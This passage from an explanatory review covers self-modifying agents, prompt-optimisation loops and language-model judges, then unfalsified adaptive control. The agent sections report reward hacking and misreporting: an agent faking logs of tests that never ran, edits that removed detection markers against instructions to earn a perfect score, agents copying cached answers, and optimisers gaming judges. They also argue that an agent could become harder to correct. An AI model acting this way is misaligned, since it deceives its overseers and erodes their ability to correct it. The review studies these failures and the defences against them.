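The theorem also assumes that human labelling habits stay the same and that models supply a constant share of the new labels. Taori and Hashimoto warn that this share may rise quickly as more people use such models. An increase from 50% to 80% would raise the limit on bias from 2δ to 5δ, even if the model stayed just as faithful.

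## Agents that rewrite their own prompts and code

A language-model agent depends on more than the model's learned weights. It also has a *prompt*, the written instructions it receives with each task, and code that gives it tools and organises its work. Developers can leave the weights alone and let the agent, or a second model, edit the prompt or the code. Such systems usually repeat a short cycle:

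1. An editor, usually a language model, reads a record of failures and proposes a change.
2. The system applies the change and scores the new version on a set of test cases.
3. If the score rises, the new version replaces the old one.

Each proposal starts from the last accepted version, so a mistaken change that passes the test stays in the agent. Later proposals draw on the failures it causes, which the editor may misdiagnose. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) planted such a mistake in the instructions of a small language model. The mistake was a false rule that counts should be written in words, so the model answered "five" where the answer key had "5". The same model then had to diagnose one such failure and revise the instructions.

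In 6 of 12 cases, the answer had followed the rule but was diagnosed as breaking it. None of the 12 revisions neutralised the rule, and two stated it more firmly. The revision prompt had asked the model to keep the answer format, but even when a new prompt allowed format changes, only 1 of 11 revisions neutralised the rule. The paper is inconsistent about whether its author or an AI assistant classified the diagnoses.

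Random errors in the score can also accumulate. In the earlier example, a change that made a system worse by e, measured with noise of standard deviation e, appeared to help in 16% of trials. Suppose a loop tries 100 changes like this and measures the current version again before each comparison. It keeps about 16 of them, which makes the system worse by about 16e, while the recorded improvements add up to about 8e. The same 100 measurements would not make a static system worse.

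### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, proposed in 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite increased its expected utility. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a practical AI agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system improves a coding agent, a Python program built around a language model with fixed weights. The agent started with only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

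In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A reasoning model usually reads the parent's log from one failed task, including the results of hidden tests, and proposes an improvement. The parent then implements the proposal in its own code. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

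After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real faults in open-source software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained better editing tools, a record of earlier attempts and a procedure for ranking several solutions. These improvements also raised scores when the agent ran on a different language model.

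*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes two kinds of false result. In the first, an agent wrote a false log of its code passing tests that had never run. The log stayed in the agent's context, and the agent later treated its proposed changes as tested.

The developers then asked the system to stop inventing tool output and rewarded it for doing so. The scoring function used special markers to detect invented output. Many of the system's proposed edits addressed the problem, but others removed the markers, despite explicit instructions not to. One of these earned a perfect score because the detector had stopped working. The developers caught this because the system kept a record of every change. This was a separate experiment, so it does not cast doubt on the SWE-bench and Polyglot scores.

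### Whether edits fix the failures that prompt them

Zhang and colleagues assume that as an agent gets better at coding, it also gets better at improving itself. Rong He used the system's public logs to test part of this assumption. Because the system chose a task at random from those the parent agent had failed, an edit aimed at that task should repair it more often than the parent's other failures.

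Of the 145 suitable edits in the logs, 12 repaired the failure that had prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected if the choice of failure made no difference. The repair rate was 8.3% for the chosen failures and 11.6% for the others. The test had about an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points for the chosen failures. The edits may still be useful, because an edit that helps with every failure equally would also show no advantage. The system's instructions called for general improvements rather than a repair of one task.

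A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run fixed about 7 of the 58 tasks and broke about 6. The average gain was only 1.1 points, but the standard deviation was 7.2, so the archive contained many better and worse agents to select from. In simulations where edits had no effect on average, selection alone raised the best score to a median of 51%, close to the observed 50%. Without an archive, the simulated median was 24% and the observed best score was 23%.

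Selection could therefore have produced most of the improvement, although the simulations used measurements from the same runs and do not rule out other causes. The improvement is still real. The strongest agents attempted 200 tasks, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is far too small for luck to explain a rise of 30 points. Selecting from undirected variation can find something better, as in the earlier example of 100 options.

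When agents edited themselves, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the first agent did all the editing. On Polyglot, the figures were 75% and 23%. The first agent became a less reliable editor as its descendants' code changed.

Rong He also ran controlled experiments in which the editor saw a failed question and its correct answer. In the first, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 180 reasoning questions and then revised its own instructions. When the original instructions were sound, its revisions fixed the failure it had been shown 51.9% of the time and other failures 27.4% of the time. But they also broke 31% of the answers that had been correct, and the average score fell by 19.0 points. Many of the broken answers were too long or in the wrong format, because the revision had rewritten the line that controlled both.

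When the instructions contained planted false rules, many failures had the same cause, and a single revision raised the score by 5.4 points on average. In a second experiment, the editor could not change the answer format, and accuracy was measured on questions it had never seen. Under these conditions, single revisions to the sound instructions lowered the same model's accuracy by at most 1.0 point on average. Loops of eight revisions raised accuracy by 13 to 15 points when the instructions contained a false rule, but by less than 1 point when they did not.

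The second experiment also varied which failure the editor saw. Showing the editor the chosen failure instead of a similar one raised its repair rate by 20.0 points for the first model. The rate rose by 6.7 points for another small model, which was not statistically significant, and did not rise for a tool-using agent whose failures shared causes. These were small models on artificial tasks, and the logs came from one larger system, so other agents may respond to feedback differently. The paper also cites a study by Melcer and colleagues in which prompt optimisation worked about as well with deliberately wrong feedback.

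### A field study of language-model judges

The Darwin Gödel Machine's score came from running programs against tests. Contracts and legal advice have no equivalent test, so many prompt-rewriting loops use a language model as the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops on contract analysis, compliance review and code quality assessment. It lists eleven failures in the judge, the scoring software, the reference labels or the optimiser's response to them.

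A judge for code quality rated software from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference ratings. One edit replaced all the grading criteria with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the scoring software entered a 3 whenever it found no rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the placeholder prompt.

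A judge that always answers 3 can have a lower average error than one that reads the code, because 3 is near the middle of the scale. If the reference ratings are 2, 3, 3 and 4, for example, a constant 3 has an average error of 0.5. A judge that reads the code but rates too generously, giving 4, 4, 5 and 4, has an average error of 1.25. In another case, correct answers scored zero because an edit changed the output from a single record to a list, which crashed the scoring program.

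Faulty labels did more lasting damage. The software that imported the labels marked a clause as compliant when a particular phrase was missing from the contract reviewer's record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. The agent correctly reported that one agreement lacked required tax clauses, but the judge marked it wrong because the label was inverted. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt to remove the apparent error. A static agent would have been marked wrong once but kept its rules.

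In a third case, the judge compared the agent's explanations with a reviewer's and favoured certain keywords. The optimiser added a standard opening full of those keywords to every explanation. The score for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

Some agents could also read files left over from earlier evaluations, and they copied the cached answers. One agent scored 100% on 47 contract cases this way, but 68.1% after Wahi removed the files and the tools for reading them. Across six suites, every run with access to the answers scored 100%, while scores without cheating ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

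The judge also made mistakes before any optimisation. It gave a program that steadily used up memory 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave the program 1. It gave another 4 to a library that contained working passwords and discarded error messages, with a comment that described the error handling as defensive. In a compliance test, it failed an agent for reporting an illegal 36-month contract term instead of a stray semicolon.

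### Attempts to improve the judge

Wahi rewrote the judge's instructions to try to correct scores that were too high. The first of six rounds measured the original judge, and the other five each tested a change on 54 software directories.

| Round | Change | Ratings that matched the reference | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 of 54 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
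| 3 | Maximum scores for programs with memory leaks | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks before the verdict | 24 of 54 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a related fault in user interfaces | 23 of 54 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score instead of after it | 28 of 54 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Only the last change clearly helped. A language model writes one word at a time, so a judge that gives its score first can only justify it afterwards. If it writes the explanation first, the explanation can influence the score. Wahi concludes that restricting what a judge can do works better than giving it advice.

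The evidence for this general rule is thin. The last round matched five more reference ratings than the round before it, but only three more than the original judge, and each round ran once. Senior engineers provided the reference ratings for 15 of the directories, and a model adjusted to agree with them rated the other 39.

The model-made ratings may also partly explain another of the eleven failures. A judge tuned on a subset of 15 directories matched human ratings 80% of the time on that subset, but only 51.9% on the full set. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning the judge had adapted to details of the subset. If the subset was the 15 directories rated by engineers, the judge matched 12 of those and 16 of the remaining 39. Some of the gap could then come from differences between the engineers' ratings and the model's.

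### The canary case and the acceptance gates

Wahi discovered the copied answers because of a badly written test. One of the 47 contract cases required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal compliance violation. No honest analysis would give this answer, so the highest honest score was 46 out of 47. Runs that copied the cached answers passed this case too.

Wahi then began planting such *canary cases* deliberately. A perfect score now triggers an audit before anyone trusts the result. The method can detect that an agent has seen the answers even if nobody knows how it got them. However, an agent could avoid detection by deliberately failing the canary, and the method does not detect other faults. For example, an agent that stuffs its explanations with keywords would still fail the impossible case, so its score would look normal.

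The redesigned loop, called PROCTOR, also divides the work. One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts an edit and a third, the "Teacher", reviews the draft. None of them can read files or apply changes. A separate coordinator does that, and an edit must pass three gates:

1. **Mechanical checks.** The edit may normally change at most two instructions and add at most one example. It must not tell the agent to read files or run commands, and the prompt must keep its required output format.
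2. **Review.** The Teacher judges whether the edit states a general rule or only memorises a test case. It cannot overrule the mechanical checks.
3. **Measurement.** The coordinator runs the training cases again and reverses the edit if the pass rate falls.

Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals in about fifty iterations. Six were edits that the Teacher had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three other edits told the agent to read files or run commands, and two added too many examples. The last two were the empty grading prompt and the passed canary case.

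The count probably overstates what the gates prevented. The study reports elsewhere that the loop had promoted the empty prompt and only a human audit caught it. The two rejections for too many examples seem to have come from inconsistent rules, since the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples while the check allowed one. The six reversals are better evidence, but they needed only a rerun of the test cases, not the rest of the design.

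The gates can still let bad edits through. The measurement gate uses the same labels as the optimiser, so deleting the tax rules would have raised the pass rate under the inverted label. An edit that leaves the pass rate unchanged stays in the prompt, so changes that the cases do not test could build up, much like parameter drift. The Teacher also shares some weaknesses with other judges. After a rejection, the optimiser can try up to three times using the Teacher's objections, and it may learn to satisfy the Teacher without improving the edit.

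On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi regards this as evidence that the improvement was general, but 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and repeating an unchanged test typically moved the result by up to one case.

The study has one author, used one family of models and ran each test once. Most suites had fewer than 20 cases. The software is private, so nobody else can reproduce the figures, and Wahi did not compare the loop with the same loop without gates. The study is better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen or how well the gates prevent them. The individual cases are still informative, because Wahi could trace each false improvement to a specific fault.

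### Unstable prompts for reading clinical notes

Loops can also go wrong when the labels come from clinicians and the scoring software works. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Massachusetts General Hospital of Pythia, a prompt-rewriting system that had to decide whether a clinical note recorded a particular symptom. The test used 200 notes to develop the prompts and another 200 to validate them. The first prompt contained only the name of the symptom, and a single language model, Llama 3.1 70B, both classified the notes and rewrote the prompts.

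Pythia had targets for *sensitivity*, the share of true cases it found, and *specificity*, the share of other notes it left out. When sensitivity was too low, it analysed the missed cases and broadened the prompt. When specificity was too low, it analysed the false alarms and tightened the prompt. The researchers measured overall performance with the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 if the system finds no true cases.

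| Symptom | Share of notes | F1 in first iteration | F1 in seventh iteration | Best F1 in any iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Brain fog after Covid | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

All these scores come from the validation notes. For brain fog, sensitivity swung between 0 and 1, and was 0 in the third and sixth iterations. Each correction overshot and prompted another in the opposite direction, as in the earlier loop whose steps were so large that its parameter kept changing sign. Accuracy was still at least 95% when the system found no cases, because 97% of the notes did not mention brain fog.

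Brain fog appeared in 3% of notes, or about six of the 200 in each set, so one note could change sensitivity by about 17 percentage points. A rule that edits the prompt in response to so few cases will often react to chance. Cagan and colleagues say the damage was inversely proportional to how common the symptom was, but this doesn't fit their F1 scores, which fell by 45% for shortness of breath and only 17% for the rarer chest pain.

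As a safeguard, Pythia already returned to the previous prompt if the F1 score on the development notes fell, and used the failed prompt as an example of what to avoid. The researchers then added a "guiding agent", which told the system to try a different direction when performance stopped improving. For brain fog, this produced the highest F1 on the development notes, 0.47, but an F1 of 0 on the validation notes. The hospital group's own summary, CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), says the guiding agent intensified the swings, but the paper reports smaller swings on the development notes and more overfitting.

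A simpler remedy was to run all seven iterations and then choose the prompt with the best development score. This "selector agent" avoided the collapse. Its brain-fog prompt had an F1 of 0.25 on the validation notes, compared with 0.058 for a list of terms compiled by experts. The list scored so low because it flagged every note, and only 3% were positive.

The selector chose the first iteration for all three symptoms. It protected the system by discarding the later iterations, so stopping after the first would have given the same prompts. It also missed the best brain-fog prompt, which had an F1 of 0.44. For shortness of breath, the guiding agent matched the selector on the validation notes, with an F1 of 0.75. The claim that selection works better than intervention therefore depends on chest pain and brain fog, and brain fog had only about six positive notes.

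### Edits to the means of correction

Pythia could rewrite its prompt but not the clinicians' labels or the formula for F1, so the errors stayed visible to the researchers. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, consider agents that can also edit how they learn from errors. They call an agent *teachable* if, after any series of permitted edits, it can still absorb new corrections and apply them generally.

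An agent could become less responsive to correction without any intention to resist. Corrections sometimes lower an agent's score on its main task, for example when people ask it to stop using a profitable shortcut. An edit that weakens the effect of those corrections would raise the score, so the loop would keep the edit. The agent could still behave well in every current test, because these tests don't measure how it would respond to a future correction.

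An agent's edits to itself can make it much harder to correct. Suppose that each correction removes a tenth of the agent's remaining error, so that 22 corrections remove 90% of it. If ten successive edits each halve the effect of a correction, the same improvement takes about 23,600 corrections. The agent still accepts every correction and its learning procedure still runs, but each correction hardly changes it.

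Wang and colleagues address the objection that firm limits on an agent's actions are safer than relying on it to learn. They accept that such limits are necessary, but point out that the limits only restrict present behaviour and do not help the agent adapt when rules or circumstances change. They also accept the objection that keeping an agent easy to change may make it worse at its task, and propose reserving a limited part of its capacity for future corrections.

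Wang and colleagues' experiment gives their argument little support. They trained one classifier for a limited amount and another for longer, then gave both the same correction. Accuracy on familiar data was almost identical, at 0.917 and 0.915. The correction improved accuracy by 0.0050 in the first classifier and 0.0044 in the second, but the stated error ranges were 0.0039 and 0.0033, so the difference could easily be chance. Neither classifier could edit its own learning rule, so the experiment did not test the mechanism they worry about.

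The Darwin Gödel Machine is a closer match to the argument, because an edit that deleted markers disabled the detector for a type of error and raised the score. However, the system could still learn, and the developers could repair the detector and try again. No experiment described here shows an agent making itself permanently harder to correct.

The risk also depends on how corrections reach the agent. If people correct the reward signal, optimising that signal favours following the correction. The argument for this risk is stronger when corrections arrive separately and conflict with the score.

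Wang and colleagues propose a second acceptance test for every self-edit. Besides maintaining performance, the edited agent would have to respond sufficiently to a fixed set of trial corrections. They stress that the test must be outside the agent's control, since the agent could otherwise weaken it. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of the program-evolving system AlphaEvolve, similarly advises them to verify that code outside the editable section is unchanged and to check winning programs on data the system has not used.

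Current systems differ in how much they protect from self-modification. Zhang and colleagues did not let the Darwin Gödel Machine change its archive or its rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can edit their own procedure for making modifications. A fault in that procedure could affect every later edit, including attempts to repair the fault.

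People still had important roles in these loops. According to Sakana AI, the Darwin Gödel Machine ran under human supervision, in isolated environments with limited web access. Its designers chose the benchmarks and wrote some of the goals. In Wahi's 2026 loops, software proposed, tested and applied the edits, but people supplied most of the reference labels and an audit found the empty prompt. Pythia needed no human guidance between iterations, but its scores depended on notes clinicians had already labelled. Agents may also need help when an approach fails, since Rong He cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues in which research agents struggled to change course after feedback.

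## Cost functions that are sure to reveal instability

In several of these loops, the reward signal kept improving while the system got worse. Control engineers have worked out conditions under which this cannot happen when the failure is instability. Their method, *unfalsified adaptive control*, uses recorded data to switch between ready-made controllers and needs no model of the plant. *The unfalsified control concept and learning* (Safonov and Tsao, 1997) laid the foundations with a theory for using past data to reject unsuitable controllers, possibly before anyone has used them. *Unfalsified Control Theory*, USC's list of early papers, includes design studies for a robot arm and a missile autopilot.

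The engineer supplies a set of candidate controllers, and a supervising program gives each one a cost based on the data so far. The program switches to the lowest-cost candidate when the current controller's cost exceeds that candidate's by more than a set margin, ε. This rule, *hysteresis switching*, prevents the program from switching back and forth over tiny differences in cost.

### Scoring controllers that are not in use

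Only one controller runs at a time, so the program has to evaluate the others on data they did not produce. For each candidate, it calculates a *fictitious reference signal*, the command that would have produced exactly the same data if that candidate had been in the loop all along.

*Unfalsified Adaptive Control* (Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon, 2007) gives an example in which the plant is ẏ = y + u, with output y and control u. Each candidate controller applies u = k(r − y), where r is the command and k is a constant gain. The loop obeys ẏ = (1 − k)y + kr, so it is stable only if k is greater than 1. The two candidates have gains of 2 and 0.5, so only the first can stabilise the plant.

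Solving the control rule for r gives the fictitious reference, r̃ = u/k + y. Suppose the gain of 2 is in use and the command is 1. The output settles at 2 and the control at −2. For the gain of 2, r̃ is −1 + 2 = 1, the real command. For the gain of 0.5, r̃ is −4 + 2 = −2. That controller would also have applied a control of −2 if the command had been −2 and the output 2, so the data fit both candidates.

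The cost compares the recorded signals with the fictitious reference. Wang, Paul and colleagues (2005), in *Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems*, give this example:

V = the largest value so far of ‖(W₁(r̃ − y), W₂u)‖ / ‖r̃‖.

Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the integral of x² from the start of the run. The designer chooses the filters W₁ and W₂, which must be stable and have stable inverses. V is high if a modest command would have produced a large tracking error or a large control signal. V can never fall because it is a running maximum.

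### Cost-detectability

Wang and colleagues' central definition describes when such a cost can be trusted. A cost function and a set of controllers are *cost-detectable* if, for any plant and any run in which the switching eventually stops, two statements are equivalent:

- The cost of the final controller stays bounded as time goes to infinity.
- The recorded data show no instability, which means that ‖(u, y)‖ stays below β‖r‖ + α for some constants α and β.

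Wang and colleagues assume that the cost never falls over time and that every candidate has a fictitious reference for any recorded data. They also assume that a candidate's cost stays bounded exactly when the recorded signals stay bounded relative to that candidate's fictitious reference.

Each controller must also have a *stable causal inverse*, which means that the program can calculate r̃ from past and present data without amplifying small differences in the data over time. Constant gains meet this condition, as do ordinary proportional-integral controllers, which respond to the current error and its accumulated total.

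If all these conditions hold, the cost and the controllers are cost-detectable. Hysteresis switching then ends with a stable system for any plant that at least one candidate controller can stabilise. The plant may be nonlinear, and the designer does not need to know which candidate works.

The proof relies on the fact that a stabilising candidate's cost stays bounded even on data from a failing controller. The candidate's own loop could have produced the same data from its fictitious reference, and a stable loop cannot amplify its input without limit. For example, the output grows as e^(0.5t) while the gain of 0.5 is in use. The fictitious reference for the gain of 2 grows just as fast, so the cost for that gain stays bounded. The fictitious reference for the gain of 0.5 is the real command, which does not grow, so the cost for that gain rises without limit.

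This is enough to stop the switching. Let M be an upper bound on the stabilising candidate's cost. A controller enters the loop only when it has the lowest cost, which is at most M, and leaves only after its cost has risen by more than ε. Since costs never fall, each controller can be in use for at most M/ε + 1 separate periods. With two controllers, M = 5 and ε = 0.2, the total is at most 52.

After the last switch, the final controller's fictitious reference differs from the real command only because of earlier data. The controller's stable inverse keeps this difference bounded. Signals that stay bounded relative to the fictitious reference therefore also stay bounded relative to the real command.

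The proof covers only the recorded signals. If a circuit saturated, as the one that hid the MH-96's oscillation did, those signals could stay bounded while the aircraft went out of control.

### When the growth cancels out

A plausible cost function can fail to reveal instability if a controller's inverse is unstable. For example, if the data and the fictitious reference both grow as e^t, each is about 22,000 times larger at t = 10 than at t = 0, but their ratio is unchanged, so a cost based on that ratio doesn't reveal the growth.

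This could happen on the same plant with the controller (s − 1)/(s + 1), in the notation used earlier for the Rohrs plant. Suppose that the command is zero and a brief disturbance reaches the plant's input. The plant's output starts to grow as e^t, as it does when nothing opposes it. The controller does not respond to signals that grow this way, so the output keeps growing.

The controller's inverse, (s + 1)/(s − 1), turns the same disturbance into a fictitious reference that also grows as e^t and is three times as large as the output. The fictitious tracking error, r̃ − y, is therefore two-thirds of the fictitious reference. With both filters set to 1, the ratio settles at about 0.67, so the cost stays bounded even though the system is unstable.

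Wang and colleagues prove that, for linear controllers with fixed coefficients, a stable inverse is necessary as well as sufficient. To prove necessity, they take any such controller with an unstable inverse and choose a plant that makes the loop's signals grow at the same rate as the fictitious reference.

An unstable inverse also makes the cost uninformative even when there is no instability to detect. Dehghani and colleagues point out that the slightest noise makes the fictitious reference grow, so the cost tends to 1 for any bounded data.

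To fix this, they split each controller into two stable parts and insert the command between them. For the controller above, the fictitious signal can then be u plus the controller's response to y. In the example, this signal equals the brief disturbance and does not grow, so the cost rises without limit as the output grows.

### Destabilising controllers in the loop

The theorem still allows the program to use a destabilising controller for a time. Dehghani and colleagues showed this with gains of 2 and 0.5, which both meet the conditions. They started with the stabilising gain of 2 and a command of sin t, and the program soon switched to the destabilising gain of 0.5.

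A short calculation shows why. Dehghani and colleagues use a cost without filters that squares the sizes and adds a small constant to the denominator. Ignoring that constant, the table gives the long-run value of this cost for several gains if the gain of 2 stays in use and produces all the data.

| Gain | Cost on the recorded data | What the loop would do with this gain |
|---|---|---|
| −0.62 | 0.76 | Deviations grow as e^(1.6t) |
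| 0.5 | 2.0 | Deviations grow as e^(0.5t) |
| 2 | 5.0 | Deviations shrink as e^(−t) |
| 10 | 2.5 | Deviations shrink as e^(−9t) |

On these data, every gain above 1 has a cost above 2, so the destabilising gain of 0.5 looks better than any gain that would work. Once the program uses 0.5 in the loop, the output grows and the cost of that gain rises. The running maximum keeps that cost high, so the program eventually returns to the gain of 2 and stays there.

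How long a destabilising controller stays in the loop depends on the plant's initial state. Dehghani and colleagues varied that state and let the program switch controllers only every five seconds. From an initial state of 0, the destabilising controller was in the loop for 5 seconds, and the control signal peaked at about 4. From 10, it was in the loop for 20 seconds and the peak was about 7,500. From 120, it was in the loop for 35 seconds and the peak was over 1.2 million.

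A large initial state causes a large error at the start, while the command is still small. This gives the gain of 2 a very high cost, which the running maximum preserves. The program then keeps the gain of 0.5 until the cost of that gain is even higher, so no limit on the delay holds for all initial states.

Allowing more frequent switching did not prevent the problem. With a minimum of one second between switches, the program switched four times and used the destabilising controller for 7 seconds in total. With a minimum of 0.1 seconds, it switched six times and used that controller for 2.5 seconds in total.

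These results do not contradict the theorem, since the program always ended with the stabilising controller, but real equipment might break before then. Dehghani and colleagues doubt that any method could avoid the problem without prior information about the plant, and note that engineers usually have some. They also suggest rejecting any candidate whose cost exceeds a preset level, although the level needs special tuning when the initial state is not zero.

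Persistent disturbances cause another difficulty. Wang and colleagues set noise, disturbances and initial conditions to zero when they describe the switching algorithm. Suppose instead that the command is zero and a constant disturbance of 0.1 acts on the example plant. With the gain of 2, the output settles at a harmless 0.1. But ‖y‖ adds up the output over time, so it keeps growing while ‖r‖ stays at zero. The loop is therefore unstable under the definition, and the cost of a good controller rises without limit.

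### A different cost for a chemical reactor

In 2007, three groups pointed out that the cost may not reveal a destabilising controller that is not in use. *Application of a New Scheme for Adaptive Unfalsified Control to a CSTR* (Wonghong and Engell, 2008) gives a short derivation. A candidate's fictitious reference is defined as a command that would have produced the recorded data if that candidate had been in use. If the data are well behaved, this command cannot be one that triggers the candidate's instability.

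For the gain of 0.5, the fictitious reference is 2ẏ − y. This is zero when the output grows as e^(0.5t), so the output can grow without any command. Almost any ordinary command would trigger this growth, but the fictitious reference calculated from stable data does not.

Wonghong and Engell warn that this makes the cost unsuitable for optimising controller settings, because the search would converge on destabilising ones. The table above shows how this could happen. An optimiser free to choose any gain would choose −0.62, which has the lowest cost of all and makes the loop diverge faster than 0.5 does.

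Stefanovic, Paul and Safonov extended the guarantee to infinite sets of controllers in *Safe Adaptive Switching Through Infinite Controller Set*. The guarantee still concerns the controller the program settles on, not the ones it tries on the way.

Wonghong and Engell estimate how a candidate's error would respond to the real command. Their program estimates the loop's response to any input by comparing the fictitious error with the fictitious reference, then applies that response to the real command. For the gain of 0.5 and a constant command of 1, the correct error is 2 − e^(0.5t), which is about −146 after ten seconds. The new cost can therefore reveal the instability without anyone using the controller.

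The test used a simulated chemical reactor in which the controller adjusts the flow to regulate the concentration of an intermediate product. There were nine candidate controllers, and after each change of set point an evolutionary algorithm produced new ones by repeatedly varying the best candidates and keeping the most successful. The costs of destabilising controllers became large even though those controllers were not in the loop. As the plant's behaviour changed, the algorithm raised the controller's gain from 10 to about 21, and eventually to 49.

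Wonghong and Engell did not run the old cost on the reactor, so their case against it rests on the derivation. The new method is more informative about unused controllers than the original, but it depends more on the quality of the data. The program needs enough data from a single controller, and the command must vary enough to reveal how the loop responds. The estimate is exact only with an unlimited record free of noise and disturbances.

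### Forgetting old data

A running maximum is also a problem if the plant changes, because a controller that failed before the change may still have a high cost even if it would now work well. Conversely, long periods of good performance can delay the detection of a new failure.

Jin, Chang and Safonov (2011), in *A Fading Memory Data-Driven Algorithm for Controller Switching*, replace the running maximum with a cost that gradually forgets. They divide time into steps and multiply the weight of old data by a factor η, such as 0.9, at every step:

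cost = [F(r̃ − y) + F(u)] / [F(r̃) + c],

where F(x) is the current x² plus η times the previous one, plus η² times the one before that, and so on. The constant c prevents division by zero.

Suppose a controller has worked well for 8,000 steps with a command of 1 and the plant then changes. With ordinary sums, the denominator is about 8,000, so the sum of the squared signals has to increase by about 8,000 to raise the cost by 1. With η = 0.9 and c = 3, the denominator is only 13, however long the controller has worked.

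Jin and colleagues simulated a plant whose response reversed sign after 1,000 to 8,000 steps. With ordinary sums, later reversals led to higher peaks in the output, but the timing made little difference with fading memory.

A fading cost can fall, so the original proof that switching stops no longer applies. Jin and colleagues therefore use a different switching rule. The program keeps a controller until its cost exceeds a threshold, then removes it from the list of available candidates, chooses another and raises the threshold. When the list is empty, the program restores all the candidates. Once the threshold is so high that a stabilising controller's cost cannot exceed it, the program switches at most 2N − 2 more times, where N is the number of candidates.

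They tested this method on Dehghani and colleagues' example with gains of 2 and 0.5. The original rule put the destabilising controller in the loop many times before settling on the other after about 25 seconds, and the control signal peaked at about 400. The new method kept the destabilising controller in the loop for less time and the peak below about 15. The proof requires a bounded command with a known upper limit, and the search may be slow with many candidates. The method does not stop the program from trying a destabilising controller.

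Forgetting can also solve the problem of the persistent disturbance. A constant output of 0.1 adds 0.01 to an ordinary sum at every step, so the sum grows without limit. The same output adds at most 0.1 in total to the fading sum.

Battistelli, Hespanha and colleagues (2013) point out in *Model-Free Adaptive Switching Control of Time-Varying Plants* that a limited memory can make the program switch forever. This can soon become a problem because, as Landau and colleagues note, a system that keeps switching between loops can be unstable even if each loop is stable on its own.

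Battistelli and colleagues keep the running maximum and reset it at certain times, instead of forgetting old data continuously. They allow a reset only when the actual ratio of recorded signals to the command is not much higher than the cost of the controller in use. The program therefore cannot discard evidence of instability that the cost does not yet reflect.

They prove that bounded commands and disturbances then produce bounded outputs for linear plants that change slowly or infrequently, provided that at least one candidate can stabilise the plant at any given time. The proof does not require the switching to stop.

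*Cost Detectability and Stability of Multiple Model-Based Adaptive Controllers* (Dogan, 2017) applies cost-detectable functions to several self-tuning controllers running in parallel. The program uses whichever controller has performed best on the data so far. The method is intended for aircraft, where adaptive controllers have limited use because they are hard to test in advance, but the evidence comes from simulations.

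### A test that may give false alarms

Cost-detectability requires the cost to stay bounded when the data show no instability and to grow without limit when they do. *Unfalsified Adaptive Control With Weak Cost-detectability* (Cheong, 2011) shows that the second requirement, called *weak cost-detectability*, is enough for hysteresis switching to end with a stable system, provided at least one candidate's cost stays bounded. A bounded cost still means the data show no instability, but an unbounded cost may be a false alarm.

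The same data can sometimes result from several different fictitious inputs, especially if the controller is nonlinear or the program also allows for signals added at other points in the loop. Cheong gets a stricter cost by using the smallest of these inputs, which makes the cost as high as possible.

In one of Cheong's examples, the plant is again ẏ = y + u. One candidate has a constant gain of 2, and the other has a gain of 1 + r, where r is the command. When r is 2, the second candidate's gain is 3 and the loop is stable, but when r is −2, its gain is −1 and deviations grow as e^(2t).

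The command was 2 for the first 500 seconds and −2 after that. With the ordinary cost, the program was using the second controller when the command changed, so the system became unstable and the program had to switch. With the stricter cost, the program had already settled on the constant gain.

With no command, the second controller would have a gain of 1, which exactly cancels the plant's natural growth and leaves the output wherever it happens to be. The recorded steady output could therefore have come from this controller with no command and only a brief disturbance at the start. Under the stricter cost, this counted as a small input producing an output that never died away, so the cost kept rising and revealed the danger.

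The same calculation can make a controller that is working well look unstable. In another example, Cheong used only the second controller and held the command constant at 2. The output settled at 3 and the recorded data showed no instability, yet the cost grew roughly as √(2t), reaching about 14 after 100 seconds. The growing cost was a false alarm for that command, but it correctly indicated that the controller could fail under another one.

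Finding the smallest fictitious input is an optimisation problem that may be too slow to solve in real time. The program can instead use any input smaller than the ordinary fictitious reference, as both examples did, or update the result only occasionally. More seriously, the stricter cost may rule out every candidate, in which case the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

### Reinforcement learning and learned rewards

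No published work seems to apply Wang and colleagues' definition to a learned reward. The closest work in reinforcement learning deals with hand-specified costs, or with methods that keep a system stable even if its reward is wrong.

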